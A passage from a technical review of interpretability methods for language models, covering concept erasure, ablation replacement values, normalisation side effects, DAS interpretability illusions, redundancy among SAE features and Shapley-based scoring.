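| Largest gradient of the True-minus-False logit | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction moved the probe's reading about three times as much as removing the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. The size of the edit doesn't explain the smaller number of flips, because removing the closest features took out more of the state (13.9 percent of its length, against 5.7 percent). But the paper's title doesn't fully fit the fourth row, where the set that moved the probe's reading the most also flipped the most answers, nearly as many as projecting out the whole probe direction (18.1 percent). Ranking features by direction alone, which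 ignores how strongly they fire, fails here. The gradient ranking also ignores firing strength, and did no better.

Across 800 statements, removing the shared features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and made the answers less accurate. The features influence which answer the model gives, but removing them doesn't make it honest. Tiwari and colleagues didn't report refitting a probe after the removal, so the result suggests that the model needs those features but doesn't show whether it needs information about truth.

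The dispute mostly disappears once one separates these two kinds of need:

| Claim | Suitable test | What the refit check adds |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs this direction | Project it out and compare with matched controls | Nothing essential |
| The model needs the variable in linearly readable form at this layer | Erase it with LEACE or Mean Projection and compare with matched controls | A fresh probe must fall to chance |
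| The model's output follows the variable's value | Replace the value with another one | A fresh probe should read the new value |

So Jiang is right that a null result from removing one direction is weak evidence about whether the model uses the variable if a fresh probe can still read it. The result does show that the model can do without that direction. A large drop in performance is more informative than Jiang allows. If later layers read only the first coordinate of $(y, y)$, deleting it breaks the model because those layers lose $y$, even though a copy remains. A drop from deleting a single direction is therefore some evidence that the model uses the variable, provided the direction doesn't also carry something else the model needs.

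Removing a direction can also do little harm because the direction carries almost no variance. In the pretrained Mamba on Parity, the probe's direction carried about as much variance as a random one, and removing it reduced performance by 0.02 percent. Jiang therefore disregards single-direction results when the probe's direction has less than three times the energy of a random direction.

A variable can be easiest to read at one layer while its direction matters most at another. On Dyck-2, the probe for Mamba-130M was most accurate at the last layer, at 99.0 percent, but removing its direction there lowered performance by only 0.7 percent, compared with 46 percent four layers earlier. A researcher who tested only the last layer would have missed this dependence.

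Canby and colleagues found that replacing a property's value is more reliable than deleting it. They studied subject-verb agreement in BERT by editing whether its hidden state represented the subject as singular or plural. They used independent probes to measure whether each edit fully changed the target property (completeness) and left another property alone (selectivity). Replacement beat both deletion methods at every layer, though no method was reliable at all layers. The deletion methods included INLP but not LEACE, so the comparison doesn't rule out that deletion would work well with a better eraser.

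### Information that linear probes miss

When every class has the same average state, a linear probe trained in the usual way can't predict the class, but later layers are nonlinear and may still be able to. For example, let $a$ and $y$ each be 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the state be $(a,\ ay)$. The average state is $(0, 0)$ for both values of $y$, so LEACE changes nothing and the probe learns nothing. A later layer could still recover $y$ by multiplying the two coordinates, since $a \cdot ay = a^2y = y$.

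Even a linear score can carry information after the class averages are equal. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 for one class, and for the other is 1 in 90 percent of cases and −9 in the rest. Both averages are 0, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95 percent of balanced cases correctly. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about metrics that measure how well a probe ranks examples.

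One of Jiang's networks may be a real case of information surviving removal. In one seed of Mamba on Parity, INLP needed to remove only 23 directions to lower a fresh probe's accuracy to 51.4 percent, but the network itself lost no accuracy. The network still needed parity at that layer, because it was the last one and the network only had to turn each state into an answer after it. The correct answers must therefore have come from information still in the edited states, in a form that the linear probe missed. The next test would be to train a nonlinear probe on those states.

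Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that a quadratic probe can still recover a concept from the covariance of a vision model's states after projection or LEACE. They applied these methods during training, which can push information into forms that a linear constraint doesn't affect, so the problem may be less common in models edited only after training.

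More powerful probes help, but no finite set of them can prove that the information is gone. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that a general method for nonlinear erasure would be intractable unless it also destroyed much else in the state, since a network could in principle store a variable in something like encrypted form. If a model keeps working after a complete linear erasure, it can do without the variable in linearly readable form at that layer. To conclude that the model doesn't use the variable there at all, we would also have to rule out nonlinear forms that its remaining layers can read.

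## Why can a removal do harm when the model did not need the content?

A removal can leave information behind, and it can also do harm unrelated to the information it deletes. Researchers can compare the damage with matched controls, and they can also change the removal itself to reduce the unrelated harm.

### What takes the place of the removed part

Suppose one coordinate of a state is 10 on English text and 12 on French text. To delete the language information, a researcher has to replace the coordinate with another number. Setting it to zero removes the information, but zero is five times as far from the English value as the French value is. The later layers never received a value near zero in training, so the model may fail on both languages even if it never used the difference between 10 and 12.

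Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the harm from an ablation into deletion, the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, the insertion of false information. Spoofing can make the network treat the input as a different one, or produce a combination of values that no input would produce. The amount of spoofing depends on the replacement value. Only harm from deletion is evidence that the model needed the content.

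| Replacement | Where the value comes from | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Fixed at zero | Nothing | Can lie far from any normal value |
| Mean | The average over a set of inputs | The usual level, and whatever those inputs share | May match no real input |
| Resampled | Another input, drawn at random | A realistic value with normal variation | Can contradict the rest of the state |
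| Counterfactual | A matched prompt that differs only in the detail under test | Everything the two prompts share | Needs hand-built pairs |
| Optimised | The constant that does the least damage | The single value that best suits the inputs | Hides any need for a constant contribution |

The mean depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. If they average over French text alone, the coordinate stays at 12 and the edit removes no information about the language. Setting the value to zero is safer for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most tokens, than for a coordinate that is always near 11.

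García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, point out that zeroing the output of a whole attention head or feed-forward sublayer is equivalent to deleting that component from the network, while using the mean replaces its output with a fixed vector. If zeroing does much more damage than using the mean, the network may rely more on the component's constant contribution than on what it computes from the input. Zeroing is therefore suitable for testing whether the network needs the component, but the mean is better suited to testing whether it needs the component's information.

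Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, uses the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\right],$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the part set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between them. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement does the average of the damage from its possible values, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

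They compared the methods on GPT-2's attention heads and feed-forward sublayers, using the Mary-and-John completion task described earlier. For the median component, zeroing did about 9 times as much damage as the optimised constant, resampling did 5.6 times as much, the mean 3 times, and the counterfactual value about 1.1 times. The choice of method also changed which components looked important. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.825 for the mean, 0.828 for resampling and 0.590 for zeroing.

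Li and Janson attribute all of the extra damage to spoofing, because the optimised constant carries no more information about the input than the other replacements do. This is right if importance means the information a component supplies. But a network may also need a component to supply a constant, and optimal ablation does not count that need, so its result is best read as a lower bound on the component's importance. If the damage is still large with the optimised constant, a badly chosen replacement is unlikely to be the cause.

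Values that are each realistic can combine into an unrealistic state. Suppose the normal states fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of one normal state, $(1, 0)$, with the second coordinate of another, $(0, 1)$. The result, $(1, 1)$, lies 41 percent further from the centre than any normal state can. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use this argument to prove that swapping coordinates produces abnormal states for almost any shape of distribution. They also measured shifts away from normal states in language models for three common methods, including SAE reconstruction. They consider a shift harmless if its direction doesn't affect later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that normal inputs don't.

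### A shorter state makes the rest look larger

Most recent language models normalise the state before each sublayer reads it. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, give the usual formula,

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|} \odot g,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $g$ holds a fixed scale for each one. Dividing by $\|h\|$ discards the length of the state, so the sublayer reads only its direction. If an edit removes part of the state, everything that remains becomes larger after normalisation.

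For a direction $u$ of length one, Pythagoras's theorem gives the exact change in length:

$$\|h - (u \cdot h)\,u\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - (u \cdot h)^2 = \|h\|^2\left(1 - \cos^2(h, u)\right).$$

Normalization after the edit scales up the remaining coordinates by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1 - \cos^2(h,u)}$, where $h$ is the original state and $u$ is the removed direction. For example, projecting the first coordinate out of $h = (12, 4, 3)$ leaves $(0, 4, 3)$ and reduces the length from 13 to 5. Divided by its length, the state was $(0.92, 0.31, 0.23)$ before the edit and is $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$ after it. The edit removed only the first coordinate, but the next sublayer receives the other two at 2.6 times their former size.

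For a subspace, the share of energy removed takes the place of $\cos^2$. Removing 40 percent of the energy enlarges the rest by 29 percent, while a random control that removes 1 percent enlarges it by half a percent. This is another reason such a control can't rule out general disruption.

*Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) shows that removing the direction after the last layer subtracts its contribution from the logits and multiplies what remains of them all by the same factor. This scaling can't change which token ranks first, but it makes the model more confident. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with a margin of 1 and is right 73 percent of the time, as its probabilities imply. Multiplying the margin by 1.29 raises the expected loss by 0.008 nats, while multiplying it by 2.6 raises it by 0.19. In earlier layers, the enlarged values pass through attention and other nonlinear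 steps, so the effect is harder to predict.

The length of the state also affects how much later sublayers change it. A sublayer reads the normalised state, so its output doesn't shrink when the state does. An output of length 2 is about 15 percent of a state of length 13, but 40 percent of a state of length 5. This effect alone may be small. Naihin and Stambler swapped either the lengths or the directions of states between random pairs of tokens in Qwen3-8B. Measured by KL divergence, swapping directions changed the predictions 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping lengths, depending on the layer.

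That result doesn't make projection safe, because projection also changes the state's direction. Stretching the edited state back to its original length wouldn't help, since the next normalisation divides by the length. A better check is to repeat the test with the divisor $\|h\|$ held at its value from the clean run. If the damage then disappears, the rescaling caused it.

Another remedy is to set the removed coordinate to its average instead of zero. Dang and Ngo note that final-layer states cluster around a shared average far from the origin, so projecting to zero can also delete part of that average. If the first coordinate in the example normally varies between 11 and 13, setting it to 12 changes the length by less than 8 percent. LEACE avoids much of the problem in the same way, because it removes only deviations from the average state.

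### Damage to other features

A removal can also damage features that overlap with the tested one. In the two-dimensional example, projecting out one direction deleted most of a second feature. The overall loss doesn't distinguish this damage from the effect of removing the tested content. Researchers can distinguish the two by measuring the intended effect on the target concept separately from the unintended effects.

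Naihin and Stambler did this for two kinds of SAE on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, each with 65,536 features. A standard SAE decides how strongly a feature fires by multiplying the feature's direction with the state, so longer states produce stronger activations. Their alternative relies mostly on the angle between the two. For each concept, they removed the features that a probe ranked as most informative, and divided the intended change in logits by the unintended one:

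| Features removed | Standard SAE | Angle-based SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 13.9 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 21.8 |

With 500 features removed, the intended effects were similar, at 0.44 for the standard SAE and 0.37 for the other, but the unintended effects were 0.30 for the standard SAE and 0.017 for the other. A researcher who measured only the intended effect would have missed almost all of the difference between the two.

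Naihin and Stambler attribute the harm to features that respond to the length of the state instead of its content. In the standard SAE, 55,789 features had no counterpart in the other dictionary, and 86 percent of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest states. Removing a set that includes such features affects many concepts at once.

The size of the edits may also contribute to the harm. On that longest quarter of tokens, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the states. Subtracting features from such a reconstruction can take away far more than the state contained, leaving a large vector that points the other way. A control that removes the same amount of energy would help separate this effect from damage to particular concepts.

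Removing only a few well-chosen features makes the problem much smaller. Naihin and Stambler removed up to ten features for Python code or French text and found almost no effect on unrelated prompts with either SAE. It therefore makes sense to start with a small set, enlarge it gradually, and check whether unintended damage grows faster than intended damage.

### Pathways that are normally dormant

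An edit can also activate a part of the network that plays no role in normal operation. The main evidence concerns swapping a value in from another prompt more than deleting one. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden values and computes

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

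Only the third value contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

The direction halfway between the first two values is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. If we run the network on $x = 1$ and swap in the coordinate along $v$ from a run on $x = 5$, the hidden state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The disconnected value supplied the difference in this coordinate between the two runs, and the edit turned that difference into activity in the dormant value, so the output changed exactly as if $v$ carried the input.

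Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2, on the Mary-and-John task. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name comes first, and that heads in later layers use this signal. The layer-8 feed-forward sublayer lies between them and contributes little. They trained a direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which swapping values changes the answer as intended. They then swapped values along it between prompts that differed only in the order of the names.

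The table gives the fractional decrease in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100 percent, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name's logit is higher on average.

| What the researchers swapped | Layer-8 feed-forward sublayer | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
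| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The feed-forward sublayer's output step reduces 3,072 hidden values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Removing the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions eliminated most of the swap's effect. Swapping the whole vector had almost no effect, and the small effect it had was helpful. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the sublayer's weights with random numbers, so the effect can't depend on anything the sublayer had learned.

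The residual-stream direction passed the same checks, although "disconnected" in this case means only that three important later heads are unaffected by it. Everything at a token position must pass through the residual stream, so the researchers recommend searching there instead of inside a component.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the check can label a direction as illusory even when everyone accepts it. In the small network, the third hidden value clearly carries the input, but the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ also has a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. By their calculation, a swap along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction fails the check.

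That calculation leaves the remaining vector at its shorter length, but Makelov and colleagues define the swap with a direction of length one. Rescaling the vector to length one makes the hidden state $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output 5, and the good direction passes. But the misleading direction $v$ also passes, because only one direction affects the output in a network with a single output number. So this small network can't show whether the check works.

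Wu and colleagues' broader point still holds, because normal states also vary along disconnected directions. A direction that the model uses can therefore have a disconnected part, and finding that part isn't enough to dismiss the direction. Whether to dismiss it depends on how much of the effect relies on the disconnected part.

They also object to the evidence from GPT-2, where the feed-forward swap changed the model's answer on only 4.2 percent of prompts. They regard this as a failure to find anything, and note that the fractional measure can reach 50 percent when the right answer's probability merely falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference in this experiment was about 3.5, so a 46.7 percent decrease is roughly 1.6, which is not trivial. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that moves the logit difference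 by half deserves attention even if it can't flip the answer alone.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such directions may not generalise to other facts. That objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which tested the direction on new names, places and sentence templates.

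Much of the remaining dispute is about whether a successful swap should establish only sufficiency or also the mechanism the model normally uses. Wu and colleagues found the information in the same place as the original measurements did. In their tests, 70 percent of swaps succeeded in the residual stream after layer 8, compared with 4 percent in the feed-forward sublayer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the researchers knew which swaps depended on them. On a pronoun task, DAS relied mainly on the planted pathways in 81 to 100 percent of its successes, except when every neuron in the pathway stayed within its normal range. Measuring how far the edited state lay from normal states didn't expose the problem, because on this task the swaps that worked through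 a planted pathway tended to lie closer to normal states than the genuine ones.

Liu and Chen then looked for natural cases. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard swaps depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30 percent of successes on subject-verb agreement looked suspicious when they barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These results suggest that dormant pathways seldom explain ordinary swaps, but the check caught at most 2.6 percent of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its normal range.

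The same problem can occur with deletion. In the small network, deleting the coordinate along $v$ when $x = 1$ changes the hidden state to $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the output falls to $2 \times (-0.5) + 1 = 0$. The direction looks completely necessary, even though deleting the first value, the second or both does not change the output. Makelov and colleagues found a related effect in GPT-2 XL with the edit $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$, which is a projection when $v$ has length one. By fitting both the direction and the length of $v$, they could make the model state a false fact, and the edit stopped working when they removed the disconnected part of $v$. An ordinary deletion allows much less freedom in choosing $v$.

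The risk should be greatest when a researcher has searched for the direction whose removal does the most damage, since gradient descent found the planted pathways so readily. In optimal ablation, the fitted constant could instead reduce the damage through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. To check a direction inside a component, a researcher can delete it again without its disconnected part, then replace the component's whole output with its mean. If deleting the one direction does far more damage than replacing the whole output, the edit may have created the dependence. The component could also contain two real contributions that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider near-perfect cancellation unlikely to be common.

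## Why can removing needed features appear harmless?

An ablation test can also miss a real dependence. The usual reason is redundancy, where several parts of the state carry the same useful information and the researcher removes only some of them. Tests of SAE features are prone to this because SAE dictionaries usually have many more features than the state has dimensions, and researchers mostly remove features one at a time.

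### Two copies, then many

Suppose features A and B both carry the information that a text is in French, and later layers need only one of them. Write $\Delta(S)$ for the rise in loss when a researcher removes the set of features $S$. Removing either feature costs nothing, because the other is still there, but removing both costs 1 nat:

$$\Delta(A) = 0, \qquad \Delta(B) = 0, \qquad \Delta(AB) = 1.$$

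A researcher who tests one feature at a time sees no damage and misses the model's need for the information.

With $n$ copies, $\Delta(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains every copy and zero otherwise. All the single scores are zero, and so are the scores for pairs when there are three or more copies. If the researcher removes the copies one after another without putting any back, the loss stays flat for $n-1$ steps and then jumps. Removing random groups doesn't help much either. With ten copies, a random half of the dictionary includes all of them about once in 1,000 tries, and each try also removes half of everything else.

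Philosophers of causation call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes that would each have been enough. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both hit a bottle with rocks. Mueller argues that any test based on what would have happened without a cause will miss causes of this kind. One remedy is to test each cause with the others absent. If Billy doesn't throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy. In the same way, removing A after B has an effect of $\Delta(AB) - \Delta(B) = 1$, although removing A first has no effect. The comparison fits only if both features contribute to the output in the unedited model. If later layers replace A's contribution only after A is removed, they are repairing the damage, which is a different process.

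The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, turns this idea into a score. For every order in which one could remove the features, record how much the damage grows at the moment when feature $i$ goes, and average over the orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[\Delta(\text{earlier removals and } i) - \Delta(\text{earlier removals})\right].$$

Two copies, A and B, can be removed in two orders. A adds no damage if it is removed first and 1 if it is removed second, so its value, the average over both orders, is one half, and B's is the same. With $n$ copies, a copy adds damage only when it is removed last, which happens in $1/n$ of the orders, so each copy's value is $1/n$. The values always add up to the damage from removing everything, so they can't all be zero when that damage is above zero.

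The exact calculation requires measuring the damage from removing every subset of features, which takes more than a billion runs for 30 features. Researchers can sample random orders instead, but with 30 copies, a given copy comes last in only one of every 30 orders on average, so the estimates are noisy unless the sample is large.

### When joint damage differs from the sum

A Shapley value of one half doesn't show that a feature has a copy. To find that out, compare the joint damage with the sum of the separate damages. The difference is the interaction:

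$$I(A, B) = \Delta(AB) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B).$$

In all three cases below, removing both features raises the loss by 1 nat and each feature has a Shapley value of one half, but the features interact differently.

| | $\Delta(A)$ | $\Delta(B)$ | $\Delta(AB)$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each contributes separately | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

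Backup copies should produce a positive interaction. A negative interaction means that the effects overlap, so the second removal destroys something the first had already destroyed. In the invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", breaking either the attention head or the neuron loses the completion, so breaking both does no further damage. People call both patterns redundancy, but single-feature scores understate the joint importance of backup copies and overstate that of features whose effects overlap.

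The sign of the interaction also depends on the measure. Suppose the right token leads its only rival by 10 logits, and two unrelated features contribute 5 each. Removing one feature leaves a margin of 5 and raises the loss by only 0.007 nats, while removing both leaves no margin and raises the loss by 0.69. The interaction is +0.68 when measured by loss, as it might be if the features were copies of each other, but exactly zero when measured by logit difference. The loss interaction is positive because either feature alone is enough for a confident answer, even if the two carry different information. When a task has a natural pair of answers, it's therefore safer to compute interactions from the logit difference.

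Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, reports a clear case of overlapping effects. The model, Geneformer, is a transformer that takes the genes expressed in one cell as its tokens. Kendiukhov removed SAE features from the same biological pathway, such as cell division, and measured the effects on other features deeper in the network. The standardised effect $d$ is the change in a later feature's activation divided by its standard deviation, and the ratio

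$$R = \frac{|d_{AB}|}{|d_A| + |d_B|}$$

is 1 if the two effects simply add up. Over 20 pairs, the median ratio was 0.74. For seven groups of three features from the same pathway, the average was 0.59. The second number adds little to the first, since each further feature only has to contribute less than the one before. If the joint effect grew with the square root of the number of features removed, for example, the ratios would be 0.71 and 0.58.

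Some of the features may act through others, which would explain the results more simply than Kendiukhov's conclusion that each feature carries a redundant copy of the pathway's information. Backup copies would give ratios above 1, but across all the groups of three, only 7 of 5,000 measured effects on later features were larger than the sum of the separate effects. The features in each group came from layers 0, 5 and 11, and a companion paper, Kendiukhov's *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), found chains that run across such layers. Removing a DNA-damage feature at layer 0 strongly reduced another at layer 5 ($d = -3.84$), and removing the layer-5 feature reduced a cell-division feature at layer 17 ($d = -2.66$). Removing the layer-0 and layer-5 features together would therefore partly remove the same signal twice.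 The one group that mixed pathways, with a ratio of 0.56, combined DNA damage with cell division, the two pathways that this chain connects.

There may also be a floor effect, because a later feature's activation can't fall below zero. If either removal alone brings it close to zero, removing both can't lower it much further. So the study shows that adding up single-feature effects would overstate the features' combined effect, but it gives no evidence that removing them one at a time makes needed features look unnecessary.

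### How dictionaries produce copies

Features can share a function by being active on the same token or by dividing the inputs among themselves. Suppose 10 percent of tokens have a certain property, and 50 features each handle a fiftieth of those tokens. Removing any one feature raises the loss by 1 nat on 0.2 percent of tokens, which averages to 0.002 nats over all tokens and is easy to overlook. Removing all 50 raises the average loss by 0.1 nats. A search for positive interactions would find nothing, because each feature's removal does damage on different tokens and the interaction is therefore zero. Measuring the damage on each feature's own active tokens would reveal it. If the features are instead true copies active on the same token, removing one does no damage even where it is active, and only removing them together shows that they are needed.

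| Source of redundancy | Are the features active on the same token? | Removal that exposes the need |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate directions | Sometimes | Both features together |
| Feature splitting | Mostly not | Each feature on its own tokens, or all of them together |
| Absorption | No, a specific feature replaces a general one | The specific feature, on its own tokens |
| Sharding by context | Rarely | Each feature on its own tokens, or their common direction |
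| Tiling of a curve | Neighbouring features are, distant ones aren't | The subspace that contains the curve |
| Information in the reconstruction error | Yes, the error is there on every token | The features and the error together |

Near-duplicates are features whose decoder directions almost coincide. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, looked for them in more than 600 SAEs and counted a pair as redundant if the cosine between the two directions was at least 0.7. They point out that training discourages features that share a direction and fire together, because a single feature could replace both with a lower sparsity penalty. The training objective usually doesn't directly penalise features that share a direction but fire at different positions. Of the redundant pairs, 21.5 percent fired at largely separate positions, and in 15.3 percent one feature's positions largely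 contained the other's. Many of the remaining pairs partially overlapped. The LlamaScope features whose tokens kept their rank after a removal may have near-duplicates that fire alongside them.

In the median SAE, the quarter of features that contributed most to the total activation had 1.64 times as many such partners as average. Researchers who start with the most active features are therefore more likely to encounter this problem. But a cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for a copy, because only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

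Zhang and Wang use "sharding" to describe near-duplicate features that divide a direction by context. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times in their sample and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. The cosine between their decoder directions was 0.74. To test whether the two features had the same effect, Zhang and Wang added each direction to the state, at equal length, on 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both additions raised the logit of the same target token, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and the patterns of change had a cosine of 0.94. Removing the "whose" feature would leave this shared direction in place after "the", so a test on all text would understate how much the model uses the direction.

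Feature splitting also divides the inputs among features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied SAE features that track a word's first letter. One dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had a feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A researcher who ablates the lowercase feature on words starting with a capital "L" will find no damage because the feature was already inactive, not because the other feature compensates for its loss.

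Absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature looks complete. The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE can build the starts-with-S direction into its feature for "short" and leave the general "starts with S" feature inactive on that word. It then needs one active feature instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty without harming the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered each one. When one fired only when another did, the SAE's general feature was inactive whenever the specific one was active, and the specific feature's direction became the sum of the two directions.

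The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B when the model had to name a word's first letter. The feature for "short" had only about a fifth of the general feature's alignment with a probe for the letter S, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the state. On this word, removing the "short" feature did far more damage than removing any other feature, and the damage disappeared when the researchers first took the probe's direction out of the feature. Removing the general feature there would change nothing because it is the wrong feature to remove, not because the model has a second copy of the letter on this token. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

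When a property varies along a curve, as the character count does in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an SAE tiles the curve with many features that each respond to one stretch of it. At a count of 42, perhaps two neighbouring features are active. Removing one of them may leave a state that later layers process as a slightly different count, so the damage can be small even though the model depends on the count. Removing an inactive feature, such as one for counts near 120, has no effect on that token.

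Finally, the reconstruction error, which no feature represents, can hold a copy of the property. Subtracting features leaves this copy in the state, and masking deletes it from both the baseline and the ablated run, so neither test shows that the model needs it. A researcher can check for the copy by training a probe on the error alone. If the probe succeeds, the researcher can then erase the property from the error and subtract the features in the same run.

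### Features that change between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same states from different random starting values will differ in some of their features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used this to sort features into stable and unstable ones and compare the effects of removing each kind.

The researchers trained 96 SAEs on the states of GPT-2 after layer 7. Each had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active per token, and each was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other 95 SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent.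 About half of the features were stable and about a tenth were unstable. With longer training, about 8 percent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mostly concerned spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro", while stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or topics. Unstable features also fired less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent. To compensate, the researchers compared masking $N$ random stable features with masking $4N$ random unstable ones, repeating each draw ten times. By these averages, the unstable set had about 1.6 times as many activations per token as the stable set, so the comparison favored the unstable features in that respect.

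The researchers measured the share of variance that the remaining features explained, and the next-token loss when they ran GPT-2 on the reconstruction from those features. Masking $4N$ unstable features reduced the explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on the loss, even for large sets. Masking $N$ stable features did much more harm on both measures. They also repeated the test with each masked reconstruction stretched back to its original length, to guard against damage from the change in length alone.

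One could conclude that the unstable features are noise, but their directions weren't random. For a set of decoder directions with singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

which equals $r$ if the directions spread evenly over $r$ dimensions. Using sets of equal size, the researchers found an effective rank of 65 percent of the state's 768 dimensions for unstable features and 81 percent for stable ones. The main directions of the unstable set from one SAE also captured the unstable features of another SAE nearly as well as that SAE's own main directions did. So the individual features changed from run to run, but the region they came from stayed much the same.

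To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dictionary of 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each artificial state was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained on these states recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly in every run. A learned feature for the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces these features spanned were more similar across runs than random ones. With so many directions in one plane, many different sets of SAE features can reconstruct the data about equally well, and the starting values determine which set the training reaches. The researchers say that this mechanism could produce unstable features, not that it explains all of those in GPT-2.

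The researchers never removed the subspace that the unstable features span, so their masking test could give the same result whether or not the model needs that subspace. Suppose three unstable features carry the same information on the same tokens, and the researchers mask a random quarter of all unstable features. The chance of masking all three is about one in 64, so the average damage would be less than 2 percent of the damage from removing the information entirely. Stable features may also have large components in the subspace, and masking even all the unstable features would leave those components in place.

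In another experiment, they pooled features from many SAEs, built new dictionaries from the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly trained these dictionaries further. The new dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as the originals, which suggests that unstable features add little. But some features drifted towards less reproducible directions during the extra training. Those directions may help reconstruction, so the experiment doesn't settle whether unstable features are needed.

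Removing the subspace would be hard because the roughly 1,600 unstable features probably span all 768 dimensions of the state, so a complete projection would delete everything. If the top 500 directions were random, they would still hold about 65 percent of the energy, and removing them would damage many stable features. A better test would first subtract the stable features' contributions from the state, then delete only the part of the remainder that lies within the top directions of the unstable set. The directions should come from a different SAE to avoid fitting the quirks of one run, and the control should remove equal energy from the remainder in other directions. Damage on the tokens where unstable features fire would then be evidence that the model needs this part of the state. The weak effects could also be accurate, since the first letters of a rare word may seldom matter for predicting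 the next word.

### Fifteen features for predicting a name

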